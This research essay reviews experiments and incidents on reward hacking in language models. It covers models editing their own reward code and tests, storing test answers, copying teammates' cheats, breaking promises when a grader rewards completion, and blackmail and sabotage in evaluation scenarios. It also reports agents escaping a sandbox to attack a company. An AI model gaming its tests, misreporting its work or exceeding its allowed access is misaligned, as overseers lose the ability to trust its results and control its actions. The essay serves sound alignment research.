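Inverse reward design seems to avoid this problem, because it doesn't take the written reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted, to be read in the context of the environment the designer had in mind. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

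P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

The expectation is over what an agent following the written function would do, and β measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true function. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method takes as given the written function, the options the designer chose it from, and how the agent would behave under it. The method also needs a prior over the true functions.

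One of the 2017 experiments closely resembles the parcel robot's problem. A simulated robot crosses a grid to reach a target, using two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training. The test grid contains lava, which one sensor reads as the target and the other as grass. A robot that takes its written reward function literally may head for the lava. Inverse reward design accounts for the possibility that the designer could equally well have written the function using the other sensor. A robot using this method plans for the worst case and goes to the real target, which both sensors identify correctly.

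In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and its designer had forgotten that lava existed. The method still steered the robot away from lava when the designer had defined reward directly on those numbers. The method did worse when the designer had defined reward on the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. It then had to fit a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to behaviour planned from those labels, which is harder than when the designer's own reward function is such a sum.

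In the warehouse example, inverse reward design would treat "maximise the count" as something the firm wrote with the old station in mind. "Maximise parcels" would have led to the same behaviour there, so both readings get the same likelihood and keep their prior odds. The method therefore leaves the robot uncertain between them. The robot sorts only because the designers added a worst-case rule with a suitable zero point. They also had to give it separate features for the count and the parcels, since the method can't be expected to work unless its prior includes something close to the true reward function.

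Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The parcel robot might likewise refuse to use a faster conveyor belt because some candidate gives it a low score. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this. With that fix, the robot would again depend on people's answers and on how it words its questions.

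## What language models do when they can reach the grader

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on coding and research tasks that a program, the grader, scores. The model often works on the same computer as the grader's tests and can read or even edit them. It is then in roughly the same position as the parcel robot when its arm could first reach the button. None of the experiments on such models used concept extrapolation, so they can only show what ordinary training instills. Turner and Byrnes disagree with Cohen about this.

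### Passing a test without doing the task

The parcel robot could raise its count without touching the button, by dropping a parcel in the right bin, lifting it out and dropping it in again 100 times. The counter would work correctly throughout. So the robot's training also fits a test reading, the hypothesis that the goal is to pass the test as literally written.

For a language model, suppose the task is a program that adds up invoices, and the grader runs five tests with known answers:

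| What the model does | Does the program work? | Tests passed as written | Score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct program | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Stores the five expected answers | No | 5 | 5 |
| Makes the grader record passes it never checked | No | 0 | 5 |

If a model's goal is to write a working program, storing the test answers doesn't help. If its goal is to pass the tests, stored answers help but interfering with the grader doesn't. If its goal is a high score, it can get one by writing a working program, storing the answers or making the grader report a false pass. Stored answers and faked passes both count as reward hacking, so a cheating rate alone can't show which goal a model has learned.

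### Training in which cheating pays

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. The early tasks rewarded flattery of a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the final task, used only for testing, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward. After training on all the earlier tasks, it edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed tests to hide the edit. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

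Editing the reward code doesn't help a model pass a test as written, so those 45 trials fit the signal reading better than the test reading, but they are only 0.14% of the total. A model that pursued only a high score should have edited the code far more often, unless it predicted that someone would notice. The model could read the code, so it didn't need to know the exploit from its pretraining text, and it had never received reward for this particular exploit.

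*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, made the exploits available throughout training. The researchers first taught a model about the exploits through invented documents or hints in its prompt, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave where cheating brought no reward. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

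Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail, and hinted in the prompt at the available exploits. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then gave the models chances to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The cheating models scored worse in these scenarios than models that hadn't learned to cheat. However, with a prompt that made passing the tests the only goal and called reward hacking aligned, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

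The added prompt didn't change which actions earned reward. Models with and without it learned the same exploits but generalised differently, so the rewards alone can't have determined what they learned. The most natural explanation is that a model treats its own cheating as evidence about what kind of system it is. Cheating without permission goes against what the developers want, and pretraining text presumably links such behaviour with untrustworthiness in general. When the prompt permits cheating, passing the tests by any means is the assigned task, so a model that cheats is still following instructions.

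This suggests that the model infers its goal partly from how people describe the situation. It doesn't show whether that goal is the score or the tests, because some exploits in Jose and Stastny's experiment bypassed the tests and others satisfied them. Blackmail and framing a colleague served neither goal. The effect may also depend on the model. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

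The researchers also tried giving the model advance permission to cheat by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

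After training on invented documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could add a new association with cheating but not override its existing association with misalignment. Pretraining documents can also affect cheating directly. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can increase or decrease how often a model does it.

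### When the tests contradict the instructions

Other researchers have tested finished models without training them further. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two standard sets of coding problems to contradict the written specification. They told each model to follow the specification, so it could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic software repairs with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems altered in the same way.

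On short problems with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose wording to 1% under instructions to stop and report flawed tests, even though the tests were the same. A model pursuing the score regardless of its instructions should have kept cheating, so GPT-5 seems to have been guessing what the user wanted. It cheated more than 85% of the time even when instructed only to follow the specification, with no mention of passing, so its default guess favoured the tests. This explanation fits OpenAI's o3 less well because it still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest wording.

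The methods of cheating are more informative than the rates. On software repairs with contradictory tests, Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, although the prompt forbade it. A model that cared about the tests as written would have had no reason to edit them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing special code for the exact cases in the tests. Such code fits both the test reading and the signal reading.

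Making the tests read-only was especially effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. A model determined to get a high score should have looked for another way to cheat, so this looks more like a narrow habit, as Turner would expect, although the model may just not have found one. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand a flawed task to a person. Handing over the task is close to asking the question that Armstrong wants an uncertain agent to ask, but the researchers had to provide the option and tell the model when to use it.

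Zhong and colleagues made these contradictions themselves, so the models can't have been trained on the altered tasks. But the models' earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, and ordinary programming text describes many of the techniques involved.

Stricter instructions also reduced cheating on security puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and recover a hidden string. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 such puzzles under three instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the strictest instruction, and four cheated more when warned.

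A model that copies a published answer to one of these puzzles passes the test as written without touching the grader, so we can't use most of this cheating to distinguish the signal reading from the test reading. As the instructions became stricter, models searched the web less and probed the test infrastructure more. This change is more informative because they seem to have kept looking for a way to pass when one route was closed, unlike Opus 4.1 when its tests were read-only.

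Models sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. The UK AI Security Institute counts leaving the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule as cheating, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

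Models also copy cheating from each other, even when it doesn't seem to benefit them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no teammates' work visible, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

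Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. Acceptance mattered, but an agent that wanted it would have avoided the rejected cheat. Neither the signal reading nor the test reading explains well why most agents copied it. They may have taken a teammate's behaviour as evidence of what is normal, or just imitated the nearest example. Vaid didn't retrain the agents, so exposure alone was enough to change what they did.

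### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct 2026 test sets a model's beliefs about its grader against its beliefs about what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a behaviour f and the developer wants the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. The researchers then measured

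Gap = logit R(grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, developer wants f)

R is the share of responses that show f, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Both sets of documents need to mention both parties. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style, it may infer that users like it too, and so adopt the style even if it cares only about users. Højmark and colleagues had this problem in earlier attempts. They tested their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer. It usually identified whom the model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

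Their clearest result concerns honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to complete its coding task. One copy has learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
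|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while choices in conflicts between users, developers and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that late versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the increase was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

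These results count against the reading that the model cared only about passing the tests. Tests in a coding task don't normally check which quotation marks a program uses, so such a model would have no reason to switch them. The late version of o3 was responding to what it believed about the grader, and it sometimes said so openly in its reasoning. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader would reward an even one and decided to satisfy the grader.

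But a model can side with its grader without trying to seize the reward channel. The experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model aim for its grader's approval. They are weaker evidence for the signal reading, because they changed the model's beliefs about what would earn approval and did not give it a way to set its own score. Both the early and late versions did sometimes search for or read the grading program, in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking.

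The method also depends on invented documents. Jose and Stastny found that such documents can leave a model with beliefs that are shallower than they look. This is a bigger problem for honesty than for quotation marks, about which a model has few existing beliefs to override. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

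Training a model to cheat can strengthen its tendency to follow the grader in choices unrelated to cheating. On one matter of style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and a version trained to reward hack, with exploits available in training, shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

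A model may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers wanting approval for its own sake more likely in current models, and warns that a desire to please the grader might not carry over to situations without a clear grader. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher reports that many people found late o3 less worrying because it seemed to want reward only within the current episode. Such a model would have little reason to protect a camera for a million years, as Cohen's agent does, but it could still tamper with a grader it could reach before the episode ended.

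### Released models at the end of 2026

The most recent models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

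| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the leading models mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and it counts against the claim that reinforcement learning must produce agents that cheat whenever they can.

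Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The models therefore shouldn't have been trained on these exact scenarios, but their developers may have trained them on similar exploits, or trained them to avoid such exploits. Any recent model's pretraining text probably also includes discussions of reward hacking.

The scores don't separate the signal reading from the test reading either because, according to Faisal, they cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. It followed the literal request without tampering with the scorer.

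An incident in July 2026 has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Faisal's account, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer, which would fit the signal reading. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers, and submitting stolen answers would pass the test exactly as written. In both accounts, the agents went well beyond their task to get a better result on it.

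A low score is ambiguous too. GPT-6.2 Astra might rarely cheat because its goal is to do the task, or because it expects graders to penalise cheating. Even a test in which the user and the grader prefer different things may not settle this, because a model can recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, a choice between a coding style that users preferred and one that the grader preferred. The model treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the way users wanted.
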